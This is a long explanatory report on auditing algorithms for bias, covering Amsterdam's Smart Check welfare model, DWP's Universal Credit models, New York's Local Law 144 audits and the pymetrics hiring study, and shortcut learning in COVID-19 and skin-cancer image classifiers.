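Amsterdam decided to equalise the third measure in the table, the share of each whole group that the model wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations harm people and that all groups should bear that harm equally. It rejected the false discovery rate as too narrowly focused on the model's efficiency.

This measure is easier to calculate than a false positive rate because the city needs to check only the flagged applications. A false positive rate also requires knowing which unflagged applications were correctly left unflagged. But the chosen measure equals the false positive rate multiplied by the share of people who should not be flagged, so even if it is equal across groups, those people may be more likely to be flagged in one group than in another. If Smart Check had wrongly flagged 15% of all applicants in each group, the base rates above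 would imply a false positive rate of about 37% for non-Dutch applicants and 28% for Dutch ones.

The difference would matter much less among ordinary applicants, most of whom have done nothing wrong. If 5% of one group and 3% of the other had done something wrong, wrongly flagging 15% of each group would mean false positive rates of 15.8% and 15.5%.

### Does improving one measure always worsen another?

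Lighthouse Reports writes that when base rates differ, reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. This is a stronger claim than the theorems support.

The first model's figures provide a counterexample. If the city had ignored a random tenth of the flags on non-Dutch applicants, their false positive rate would have fallen from 43.9% to 39.5%, the share flagged from 53% to 48%, and the share of the whole group wrongly flagged from 17.7% to 15.9%. All three would have moved closer to the Dutch figures. The false discovery rate would have stayed at 33.3%, and no gap between the groups would have grown. This would be a crude remedy, since the city would miss more real problems and would be treating people differently by nationality.

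Better prediction could narrow every gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, although the theorem rules out complete equality on every measure. Out of 1,000 Dutch applicants, the first model flagged about 209 correctly and 137 wrongly. If more informative data let it flag 259 correctly and 143 wrongly, with no change for non-Dutch applicants, the Dutch false positive rate would rise to 27%, the false discovery rate would fall to 36%, and the share flagged would rise to 40%. All three would be closer to the non-Dutch figures.

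The journalists' claim better describes what happens when a city adjusts a model without making it more accurate. If the city raised the threshold for non-Dutch applicants, for example, normally only the strongest cases among them would still be flagged. Fewer would be wrongly flagged, but the remaining flags would be more reliable than before, so the gap in false discovery rates would grow.

### Reweighting the training data

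In May 2022 the city ran the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Officials re-examined the flagged applications, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag non-Dutch nationals than Dutch nationals, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women, according to the Pulitzer Center.

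The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which agencies rarely do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers were biased in the opposite direction, against women and Dutch nationals.

That contrast looks odd, because the model had learned from cases that city staff had investigated. Staff may have investigated Dutch applicants on weaker grounds. More of those investigations would then have found nothing, and the model would have learned to associate characteristics common among non-Dutch applicants with a worthwhile investigation. The base rates of 47% and 60% fit this explanation but do not prove it.

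To correct the bias, the city reweighted the training data, which means that some cases counted for more than others during training. The standard method gives each case the weight

weight = share of all cases with this label / share of this group's cases with this label.

Suppose two groups are the same size, and 50% of Western cases and 60% of non-Western cases are labelled "investigation-worthy". The overall share is then 55%. Each labelled Western case gets a weight of 55/50, or 1.1, and each labelled non-Western case gets 55/60, or about 0.92. Among cases without the label, Western cases get a weight of 0.9 and non-Western cases 1.125. After weighting, the labelled share is 55% in both groups, so the model is less likely to learn to associate signs of a non-Western background with the label. Amsterdam changed its weights in the same directions.

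In the city's tests, Western and non-Western applicants were now almost equally likely to be wrongly flagged, and so were Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. The model also seemed about 20% more accurate than caseworkers at finding applications worth investigating.

Lighthouse Reports found that the correction substantially widened the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants. It also substantially widened the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and people without children, which had already been to the parents' disadvantage. The city had not checked whether the model treated parents differently and had not tried to correct the bias against men.

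Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that reweighting by nationality would not guarantee fairness for combinations of characteristics. The model might still discriminate against migrant women, or against migrant women in certain postal codes, and bias would be harder to test for in each smaller group.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the city used the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 incoming applications. This time, a flag could lead to a real investigation.

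The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch nationals. The number of investigations rose, although the model was meant to reduce it. Flagged applications deserved investigation about as often as those that caseworkers used to pick.

That last comparison is weaker than it sounds because, according to Lighthouse Reports, the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, leaving the city with no human decisions on the same applications. Pulitzer Center, however, describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model. If that review took place, it apparently did not give the city a usable comparison.

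When the city announced the pilot in the national Algorithm Register, it claimed that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics. The entry, last changed in September 2025, still includes that claim, although it lists the model as out of use.

### Why the bias reversed

The rise in investigations is the easiest part to explain, because a model trained on data in which half the cases deserve investigation will give scores that are too high when few applicants deserve it. If the true share among ordinary applicants were 7%, and the training cases were otherwise typical, a score of 0.56 would correspond to a real probability of about 9%. Lighthouse Reports concluded that the threshold was too low and that raising it would have been easy.

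A higher threshold would have reduced wrongful flags in every group, but a low threshold alone doesn't explain why the bias changed direction. The unusual training data may be part of the reason. The city chose its weights to cancel a difference between groups in 3,400 past investigations. If that difference was smaller among the people who applied in the summer of 2023, the same correction would overshoot and create a bias against Dutch applicants. This explanation fits the result for nationality better than the one for gender, which the weights were not meant to correct.

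The difference could also be due to chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 men and 98 women. Women would be 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged, but the 95% confidence interval would run from 7% less likely to 62% more likely. With twice as many wrongful flags among the same number of people, it would run from about 2% to 47% more likely. The percentage alone is therefore weak evidence of a lasting bias against women.

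Three months of data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted about 12 more months to test and refine the model. At the same rate of applications, a year would have brought in about four times as many cases and roughly halved the uncertainty. It would also have exposed many more people to a model that the city already suspected of bias.

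### The decision to stop

Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot in late November 2023. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm that showed "enormous bias". De Koning thought the city could not say definitely that the model did not discriminate, though he and others on the project did not see this as a reason to abandon it. Bodaar told reporters in 2025 that the city would not use AI to assess welfare applications again.

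The Participation Council, a committee of benefit recipients and their advocates, had objected from the start. Its advice led the city to use fewer variables and drop age. In March 2022 the council called for an end to the experiment. It argued that screening everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, an objection that better error rates would not have answered.

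Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, pointed out that stopping the pilot sent applicants back to caseworkers whose decisions were also biased. Amsterdam promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times. The city said the project cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte. It had hoped to save €2.4 million a year.

### The UK welfare department's live test

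The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing an AI model to select Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (19 November 2026). Universal Credit is the country's main working-age benefit. The reviews check whether claimants are getting the right amount, and can uncover underpayments as well as fraud, as Welfare Benefits Unit's *Targeted Case Review* explains. DWP says its staff will make all the decisions.

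On 9 October, an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation, how many referrals proved correct, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic. In UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), the department replied on 22 October that it does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This may be consistent with the test, because a case review is not formally a fraud investigation, but the reply included no rates or other information about how such models treat different groups.

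DWP's published fairness figures are for an older model, which looks for fraud in requests for advances, the early payments to people waiting for their first Universal Credit payment. The department promised to publish its bias analysis after criticism from a parliamentary committee, according to Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) covers requests from April 2024 to March 2025. In the table, 1 means the same rate as the comparison group, and a referral counts as correct if an employee then refused the payment.

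| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of referral | Likelihood that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16 to 24 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | Aged 35 to 44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | Aged 35 to 44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |

For people aged 66 and over the ratios were 49.24 and 0.23, but they made up only 0.1% of the data.

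DWP does not expect fraud to be evenly spread, so it expects some groups to have more referrals than others. It looks for a mismatch between the two columns, and found one for non-UK nationals and for people over 45. It decided to retrain the model, but saw "minimal concerns" of discrimination and kept the model running.

The results look worse by Amsterdam's measure, the share of a group that is wrongly referred, which is the group's referral rate multiplied by the share of its referrals that are wrong. Non-UK nationals had 2.27 times the referral rate of UK nationals, and their referrals were no more likely to be correct, so they were at least 2.27 times as likely to have a legitimate request referred. People aged 55 to 65 were at least 2.8 times as likely as those aged 35 to 44. A wrong referral does less harm than in Amsterdam, since the typical delay before payment was one day.

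The IMA (2026), a watchdog for EU citizens' rights in the UK, reported that after seeing confidential DWP data, it was satisfied that nationality was not a risk factor in the model. Smart Check didn't use nationality either, so this assurance is not enough to dismiss the difference in referrals.

Unlike Amsterdam's test, DWP's advances test has staff also review a random sample of requests that the model rated low risk, without telling them the rating or that a model made the referral. This makes their decisions a better check on the model and should allow the department to estimate false positive rates. By the department's own comparison, the model found fraud 2.9 times as efficiently as random selection. The direct savings were still modest, at under £5 million in three years from about 7,000 refused requests, according to a letter quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s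 UC anti-fraud algorithm?*.

Age is the only characteristic in the published analysis that DWP counts as protected by equality law. DWP does not count nationality, although the Equality Act's definition of race includes it. The analysis has no figures for ethnicity, sex or disability because fewer than 70% of the claimants the model flagged had answered DWP's optional equality questions. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reported that an earlier internal analysis found differences by disability and marital status. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* describes internal documents that show disparities in several of DWP's pilot models. If claimants selected for case reviews are as reluctant to answer the equality questions, DWP will be unable to check the new model for racial bias, even using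 every record it holds.

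## New York's hiring-audit law and four million pymetrics applications

Amsterdam chose to test its own model for bias, but New York City requires such tests of employers that use software to screen job applicants. The city's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was the first in the world to require companies to commission and publish bias audits of commercial algorithms, according to *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024). A study of one vendor's records has since found disparities that do not show up in the kind of calculation the law allows.

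### What the law requires

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and its rules cover tools that use statistics, machine learning or AI to score, classify or recommend people for hiring or promotion. A tool falls under the law only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to override other conclusions. An employer that treats the score as one of several equal factors is outside the law, and employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

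An employer may use a covered tool only if an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The vendor may change the software long before the next audit is due. The auditor must have no part in developing or using the tool and no financial stake in the employer or vendor. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Applicants may ask for a different selection process, but the employer need not offer one. Fines run up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of use counts as a separate violation.

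### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the share of its applicants that the tool moves forward, and then

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the most selected group.

In the city's worked example, a tool selects 412 of 797 white applicants (52%) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (44%). White applicants have the highest rate, and dividing the Black applicants' rate by it gives an impact ratio of 0.84. The auditor repeats the calculation for men and women, and for combinations of race and sex, such as Black women.

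Under the four-fifths rule, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact, meaning that a selection method puts a group at a substantial disadvantage. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) points out that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against job discrimination, calls this "merely a rule of thumb". A low ratio can start an investigation but does not prove that the employer broke the law. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* (2026), Burrows, a former chair of the commission, explains that the legal question is whether a screening method measures what the job requires. She also warns that the Trump administration is attacking this branch of civil rights law, which makes the federal consequences of a low ratio uncertain.

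The ratio is easy to calculate but can mislead when selection rates are very high or very low. If a tool passes 98% of one group and 90% of another, the ratio is 0.92, even though the second group is rejected five times as often. If it passes 3% and 2%, the ratio is 0.67, even though the rates differ by only one percentage point. In small groups, a single selection can also change the ratio substantially. In the city's example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, for a ratio of 0.79. One more selection would have raised it to 0.90. The rules let auditors leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

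For tools that give scores, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. Employers often use a much higher cutoff. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply and 500 of each score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1. If the employer then interviews the 200 highest scorers, and 130 of them are men, women's selection rate is 54% of men's.

### What the calculation leaves out

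The impact ratio measures statistical parity, so a tool that chose applicants at random would tend towards a perfect ratio. The law does not require evidence of validity (that high scorers do the job better than low scorers would) or error rates, such as the share of capable applicants that the tool rejects. An employer, like a bank that refuses a loan, normally never learns how a rejected applicant would have performed.

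Audits must cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age, disability or pregnancy. Gerchick and colleagues cite research that attributes these omissions partly to industry lobbying. Employers also don't have to act on the results. In another of the city's examples, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit" and white applicants have an impact ratio of 0.58. Under Local Law 144, the employer could publish that figure and keep using the tool, though separate anti-discrimination laws would still apply.

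The rules on data are also loose. An auditor can pool the records of many employers, even if they used the tool to fill different kinds of jobs. An employer can rely on the pooled result if it contributed some of its own records or has never used the tool. If there are too few real records, the auditor can use test data, for which the city sets no standards. However, auditors may not use software to guess applicants' race, so the calculation excludes people who decline to state it.

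### What employers published

Wright and colleagues found only 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. They called the situation "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without a published audit is breaking the law or has decided that the law does not cover its tool.

Gerchick and colleagues searched for more than a year and found 44 reports containing 116 audits, from about 2% of the Fortune 500 companies. Only 13 of the 25 reports they found from 2023 had a successor in 2024. Some of the test data were worthless as evidence, since one set of applicant scores came from a random number generator and another gave every group the same selection rate. Several employers' reports on tools from HireVue, a large vendor, seemed to repeat the same underlying analysis, so readers could not tell how the tool had treated any one employer's applicants.

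In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier collection, in which 96% of the ratios were above 0.8. Those 13 reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each, so a report could easily include a low one even if nearly all the others were high. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparisons by sex alone.

Missing demographic data make even the high ratios doubtful. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 applicants known to be Asian and 55% of the most selected group, for a ratio of 0.91. Another 100 applicants did not state their race. If all of them were Asian, the true Asian selection rate could be from 25% to 75%, and the ratio from 0.45 to 1.36. On this deliberately extreme assumption, 70% of the published ratios that the team could check might be below 0.8. The share falls to 28% if the applicants who did not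 state their race had the same racial mix as the rest.

### The Comptroller's audit and what has changed since

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies in the state, published a review of how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had checked 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

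Timko and Schmidt of DCI Consulting, which sells such audits, report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the potential violations concerned the audits' quality, data, methods and publication, and the auditors' independence. The 32 companies came from researchers' lists of employers that had published audits, so the comparison shows how poorly the city checked those employers but does not cover the many that published none.

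The city relied mainly on complaints to find violations, and the complaints process barely worked. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer. The city also asks people who complain to name the tool, which they can hardly do if the employer hasn't disclosed using it.

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Those it accepted included better handling of complaints and closer checks of published audits. It refused to set up a process for finding violations that no one had complained about.

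The department's capacity has grown since then. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a more aggressive commissioner, Sam Levine, with a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Levine's AI strategy emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026). The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires a study of how such tools affect employees. These developments suggest that stronger enforcement is coming, but they do not show that it has begun. When Cunningham and Witt (2026) surveyed employment law on AI in August, the development they highlighted under Local Law 144 was still the Comptroller's audit.

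### How pymetrics scored applicants

The most detailed evidence about a hiring tool in use comes from outside the city's system. For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained records from pymetrics, a company that screens applicants through online games. The records cover 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

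Applicants played 12 or 16 games meant to measure traits such as risk-taking, trust, planning and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from random people in its database. The model therefore measured how closely an applicant's play resembled that of current employees, rather than how well the applicant would do the job.

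The model scored each applicant between 0 and 1, and pymetrics recommended those above 0.5, about 58% of applications. Some clients divided the scores into more categories, but Bommasani and colleagues used this two-way split, as the company did in its own research. They assumed that employers rejected most applicants whom pymetrics did not recommend, because the average position attracted 2,404 applications.

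### The same records, pooled and by position

Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of applications from Black applicants and 58.3% of those from white applicants, giving an impact ratio of 0.90, above the 0.8 threshold. Bommasani and colleagues got a quite different result when they analysed each position separately. They tested positions where at least 30 applicants had stated their race, and counted adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. The last three columns of the table are corrected for testing many positions at once, as explained below.

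| Group | Recommended, all positions pooled | Positions tested | With adverse impact | After correction | Share of group's applications sent to those positions | Share of group's applicants who applied to at least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% | 30.7% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% | 18.5% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% | 2.0% |
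| White | 58.3% | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% | 1.1% |

An invented vendor with two clients shows how pooling can hide a disparity, or even two:

| Job | Black applicants recommended | White applicants recommended | Lower rate / higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 70 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.71 |
| Finance | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both together | 110 of 200 | 110 of 200 | 1.00 |

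The warehouse tool disadvantages white applicants and the finance tool disadvantages Black applicants, but the pooled ratio shows no disparity. The warehouse tool's bias does not help Black people applying for finance jobs.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* uses a similar example to explain the study. But in the pymetrics records, only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants after correction, so large disparities rarely ran in opposite directions. Dilution was probably more important. If ten jobs are equally popular, and nine have a 60% recommendation rate for both groups while the tenth has a rate of 60% for white applicants but 30% for Black applicants, the pooled rate for Black applicants is 57%, which is 0.95 times the white rate.

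Federal guidelines apply the four-fifths rule job by job, but Local Law 144 allows the pooled calculation, and the city's own example merges applicants from several employers. If an auditor had pooled the pymetrics records, every client, including those whose own positions had adverse impact, could have published the same reassuring ratio of 0.90.

### Testing hundreds of positions at once

A low ratio at one position may be due to chance. To check, Bommasani and colleagues calculated

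*z* = (*s*₁ − *s*₂) / √(*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)),

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are their numbers of applicants, and *p* is the selection rate for both groups together. The bottom half of the formula is roughly the gap that chance alone would typically produce. A result further from zero than 1.96 would occur less than 5% of the time if the tool treated the groups equally.

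For the finance job above, *p* is 0.5 and *z* is −0.20/0.071, or about −2.8, so the gap is significant. If only 20 people from each group had applied, with the same selection rates, *z* would be about −1.3. The impact ratio would still be 0.67, but the gap would not be significant.

With 772 positions to test, chance could produce dozens of significant gaps even if every model were fair. Bommasani and colleagues therefore used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which aims to keep the false discovery rate to 5% or less. It works on p-values, which give the probability of a gap at least as large as the observed one if the tool treated both groups equally:

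1. Rank the p-values from smallest to largest, say 0.001, 0.012, 0.028, 0.045 and 0.30 for five positions.
2. Give each a limit of 5% times its rank divided by the number of tests, here 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05.
3. Find the last p-value that is within its limit, here the third.
4. Count that result and all those ranked above it as significant.

The fourth position would have passed an ordinary test at 5% but fails this one. In the pymetrics records, the correction cut the number of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants from 136 to 82. If it works as intended, about four of the 82 would be false alarms. There could be somewhat more, because the researchers compared each group with the group that did best at that position, and choosing that group after seeing the results exaggerates gaps. A regulator deciding which employers to investigate may still prefer the uncorrected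 figure, accepting more false alarms in exchange for more leads.

### Applications and applicants

The 82 positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all applications from that group. Those came from 36,921 people, or 30.70% of Black applicants. The share of applicants is higher because a person who sends several applications counts as affected if even one goes to one of these positions. If ten people send two applications each, and five of them send one to such a position, that is 25% of applications but 50% of applicants. Stanford HAI mistakenly reports the shares of applications as shares of applicants, saying that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants applied to positions with adverse impact.

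If Black applicants to the 82 positions had been recommended at the same rate as the most recommended group, another 11,513 of their applications would have received a recommendation, about 7% of the total they sent. For Asian applicants, the equivalent number was 29,320, about 4%. Neither figure in the previous paragraph is the share of people who lost a recommendation because of the disparity.

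The flagged positions made up only a tenth of the positions tested but received a quarter of Black applicants' applications. This is partly because a gap is more likely to be statistically significant at a position with many applicants. The share was even larger for Black women. After correction, 8.5% of the positions tested for them had adverse impact, and those positions received 44% of their applications.

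### Rejection everywhere

When many employers use the same vendor, the same person may be rejected repeatedly. Bommasani and colleagues use the term "systemic rejection" for cases where an applicant is not recommended for any position they apply to. This happened to 10% of people who applied to four positions and 4% of the 522 who applied to exactly ten, or about 20 people. More than 84% of applicants applied only once, so pymetrics could not have rejected them repeatedly.

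Some people would be rejected everywhere by chance. If four positions each independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, about 3% of people would be rejected by all four (0.418⁴). The researchers calculated a baseline for chance rejections using the actual rejection rates of the positions each person had applied to. For every number of applications, more people were rejected everywhere than this baseline predicted.

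Some employers shared a model, so an applicant would get the same score from each. The researchers found 42 such models, but few people applied to two employers with the same one. More often, the models were separate but similar, and they all scored an applicant on the same game results, which pymetrics kept for 330 days. One bad session could therefore affect every application the person made during that time.

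For comparison, the team reanalysed an experiment in which Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. Rejections there were close to the baseline. Among invented applicants with two applications, 58.2% were rejected twice, compared with a predicted 57.7%. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that the excess at pymetrics may therefore result specifically from relying on one vendor.

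That comparison is weaker than it looks because Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be equally appealing, whereas real applicants differ in ability. If some people are poorly suited to most of the jobs they apply for, even employers that don't share a vendor will tend to reject them repeatedly. The pymetrics records therefore cannot show how much of the correlation between rejections came from sharing a vendor. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to have several vendors assess the same real applicants.

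The team also tested whether people could avoid being rejected everywhere by applying more widely. It had pymetrics run 1,000 randomly chosen applicants through 495 models and got usable results for 939. The least successful person passed 52 models. Since no one applies for every job, the researchers then limited each person to models that shared at least one applicant with the person's own. This left about 145 models per person on average, from which the researchers drew random sets. People needed 25 applications to bring the chance of rejection everywhere below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent. In a sample of 939, 0.1% is about one person, so the figure of 25 is less certain than the finding that people would need considerably more than ten.

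### What the records cannot settle

About 60% of applicants did not state their race. Bommasani and colleagues think they probably undercounted adverse impact, because more complete data would have let them test more positions. But if applicants who state their race perform differently in the games from those who don't, the measured gaps could be too large or too small. US racial categories and the four-fifths rule also fit some applications poorly, because India and the UK were common countries of residence and London was the most common city.

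The records contain no measure of job performance, so the researchers could not tell whether the people pymetrics rejected would have done the work well, or whether a less discriminatory model would have served employers equally well. An employer accused of discrimination would dispute both points. The researchers also lacked employers' final decisions, and their results may not apply to vendors that screen CVs or video interviews.

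### Why earlier studies found no problem

Researchers at pymetrics had published their own analysis in 2023. They pooled all the applications and found no racial gap large enough to prompt scrutiny under the four-fifths rule. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result when they pooled the applications, and the two teams disagree only about whether pooling is the right way to apply the rule.

A 2021 audit, led by Christo Wilson and funded by pymetrics, inspected seven models and confirmed that the company constrained them during training to avoid adverse impact. Lewis Baker and Frida Polli co-wrote both the audit paper and the company's 2023 study. The audit's finding could be correct and still be consistent with the 2026 results, because a model can select groups at equal rates among the people used to develop it but at unequal rates among later applicants if their game results follow a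 different pattern. Seven models are also too few to rule out a problem that affects a minority of positions. If 10.6% of positions have adverse impact, a random sample of seven would include none of them about 46% of the time.

The contract for the 2026 study protected the researchers better than many auditors' contracts do. The company had 30 days to review a draft and could remove only confidential information. It could delay publication by up to another 30 days to file patents, but it could not veto the findings. If the findings were negative, it could start fixing the problems and have its efforts described in the publication.

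But the company had no obligation to share the records, and either side could end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The researchers' access expired at the end of 2025, and the contract required them to delete the data within 24 hours and forbade them to pass it on, so anyone who wants to check their calculations needs new permission from the company. Bommasani and colleagues worry that their results will discourage other vendors from cooperating, and recommend that legislators consider making access for researchers compulsory.

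## What skin-cancer classifiers look at

The pymetrics records showed which applicants the models rejected, but not which game results contributed to the rejections. Auditors who can run and inspect a model can investigate the reasons for its outputs. Researchers have done this with classifiers that estimate from a photograph whether a skin lesion, such as a mole, is melanoma, the deadliest form of skin cancer.

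The main worry about skin-cancer classifiers is that they may take shortcuts, relying on features that accompany the diagnosis in their training images but do not indicate disease. For example, doctors often mark suspicious lesions with ink, so a classifier can learn to associate ink with cancer. According to The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, one classifier produced 40% more false positives on images with such markings.

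### COVID-19 models that failed at new hospitals

Early in the pandemic, several groups reported neural networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays almost perfectly. Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee examined such models in a 2021 study, which DeGrave (2024) includes in his thesis, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI*. Many of the groups took their COVID-19 images from one source and the rest from another. Any difference between the two sources, such as the style of lettering on the X-rays, therefore separated COVID-19 patients from everyone else.

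The researchers rebuilt a typical dataset by combining 408 images, many of them from figures in scientific papers, with 112,120 from a single US hospital. They assembled a second dataset from hospitals in one region, where the two sources were more alike. For a third, they took patients with and without COVID-19 from the same hospitals over the same period. The table gives the area under the ROC curve for models trained on each.

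| Training data | New images from the same sources | Images from other hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| First dataset | 0.992 | 0.76 |
| Second dataset | 0.995 | 0.70 |
| Third dataset | 0.79 | 0.80 |

A score of 0.5 is chance, so the first model lost about half its advantage over guessing when it was tested on images from other hospitals. Nine other model designs, including three that other teams had used specifically for COVID-19, also did much worse on those images.

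To find the shortcuts, the team used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often highlighted the edges of the image and the marker that labels the left or right side of the body. The team then swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without. The model's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the X-ray without it rose from about one in a million to about 50%. Swapping random patches of the same size had as large an effect less than 1% of the time.

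Cropping the X-rays to remove the markers did not improve results at other hospitals, probably because the models relied on other shortcuts, such as the patient's position. Better data helped more: the model trained on the third dataset did better at other hospitals than the one trained on the second, with about a twentieth as many images.

External validation, which exposed the weakness of Epic's sepsis model, can miss some shortcuts. In both of the first two datasets, men were more likely than women to have COVID-19. A model that inferred a patient's sex from the X-ray could use it to predict COVID-19 at either set of hospitals without detecting the disease.

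### What a saliency map leaves out

The simplest saliency map measures how much the model's score would change if each pixel changed slightly. For score *S* and pixel *xᵢ*, the value on the map is

∂*S* / ∂*xᵢ*.

If brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises the melanoma score by 0.0002, the pixel's value is 0.02. Software then colours the pixels with the largest values. A popular variant, Grad-CAM, does a similar calculation in one of the model's last layers, which gives a coarser map. Other methods blank out parts of the image and record how the score changes.

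Such maps show where a model is sensitive, but not what it responds to there. Location was enough to identify the X-ray markers, which occupy a small area of their own. In a photograph of a mole, the colour, texture and pattern of pigment overlap, so a bright patch over the mole could mean that the classifier responded to any of them. Lighting is even harder to identify because it affects the whole image.

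Some maps barely depend on what the model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* by replacing a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, and recalculating the maps. This erases what the model has learned, so the maps should look quite different. The simple maps and Grad-CAM did change, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM gave almost the same maps as before. The maps from these two methods resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

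In a second test, the team trained models on images with shuffled labels, so there was no real pattern to learn. Some methods still produced maps that highlighted the object convincingly. With integrated gradients, a widely used method, a bird's shape was still visible after the team had randomised many layers, even though the map's positive and negative values no longer matched the originals. Someone judging these maps by eye could easily accept an explanation of a model that no longer worked.

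*Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) found that the result of a sanity check depends on both the model and the saliency method, so auditors need to test each combination they use. A map that passes depends on the model's weights but may still be uninformative. The number of images also matters. Several groups that built COVID-19 models published saliency maps for one to three X-rays and reported no shortcuts.

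### The five classifiers

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used a different method to audit five skin-cancer classifiers. They posted a first version of their paper in May 2023 as *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*. The final version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers*, appeared online in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* that December.

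| Classifier | Origin and use | Training images |
|---|---|---|
| Scanoma | Smartphone app, available to the public | Unknown |
| Smart Skin Cancer Detection | Smartphone app, available to the public | Unknown |
| ModelDerm 2018 | Academic model; a later version has approval for use in Europe | Ordinary photographs |
| DeepDerm | Copy of an academic model once praised for "dermatologist-level" performance | Both types |
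| SIIM-ISIC | Smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition | Dermoscopic images |

Dermoscopic images are taken with a magnifying instrument that also shows deeper layers of the skin. Ordinary photographs are closer to what a phone user would submit. According to Stanford HAI's *Peering into the Black Box of AI Medical Programs* (2024), US regulators had not yet approved any image-based AI model for dermatology, but many such tools were available in app stores.

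The audit needed access to the models themselves. The researchers extracted the two apps' models from their Android installation files. The developers of some other prominent classifiers declined to share their models, and ModelDerm's developers declined to share their newer version.

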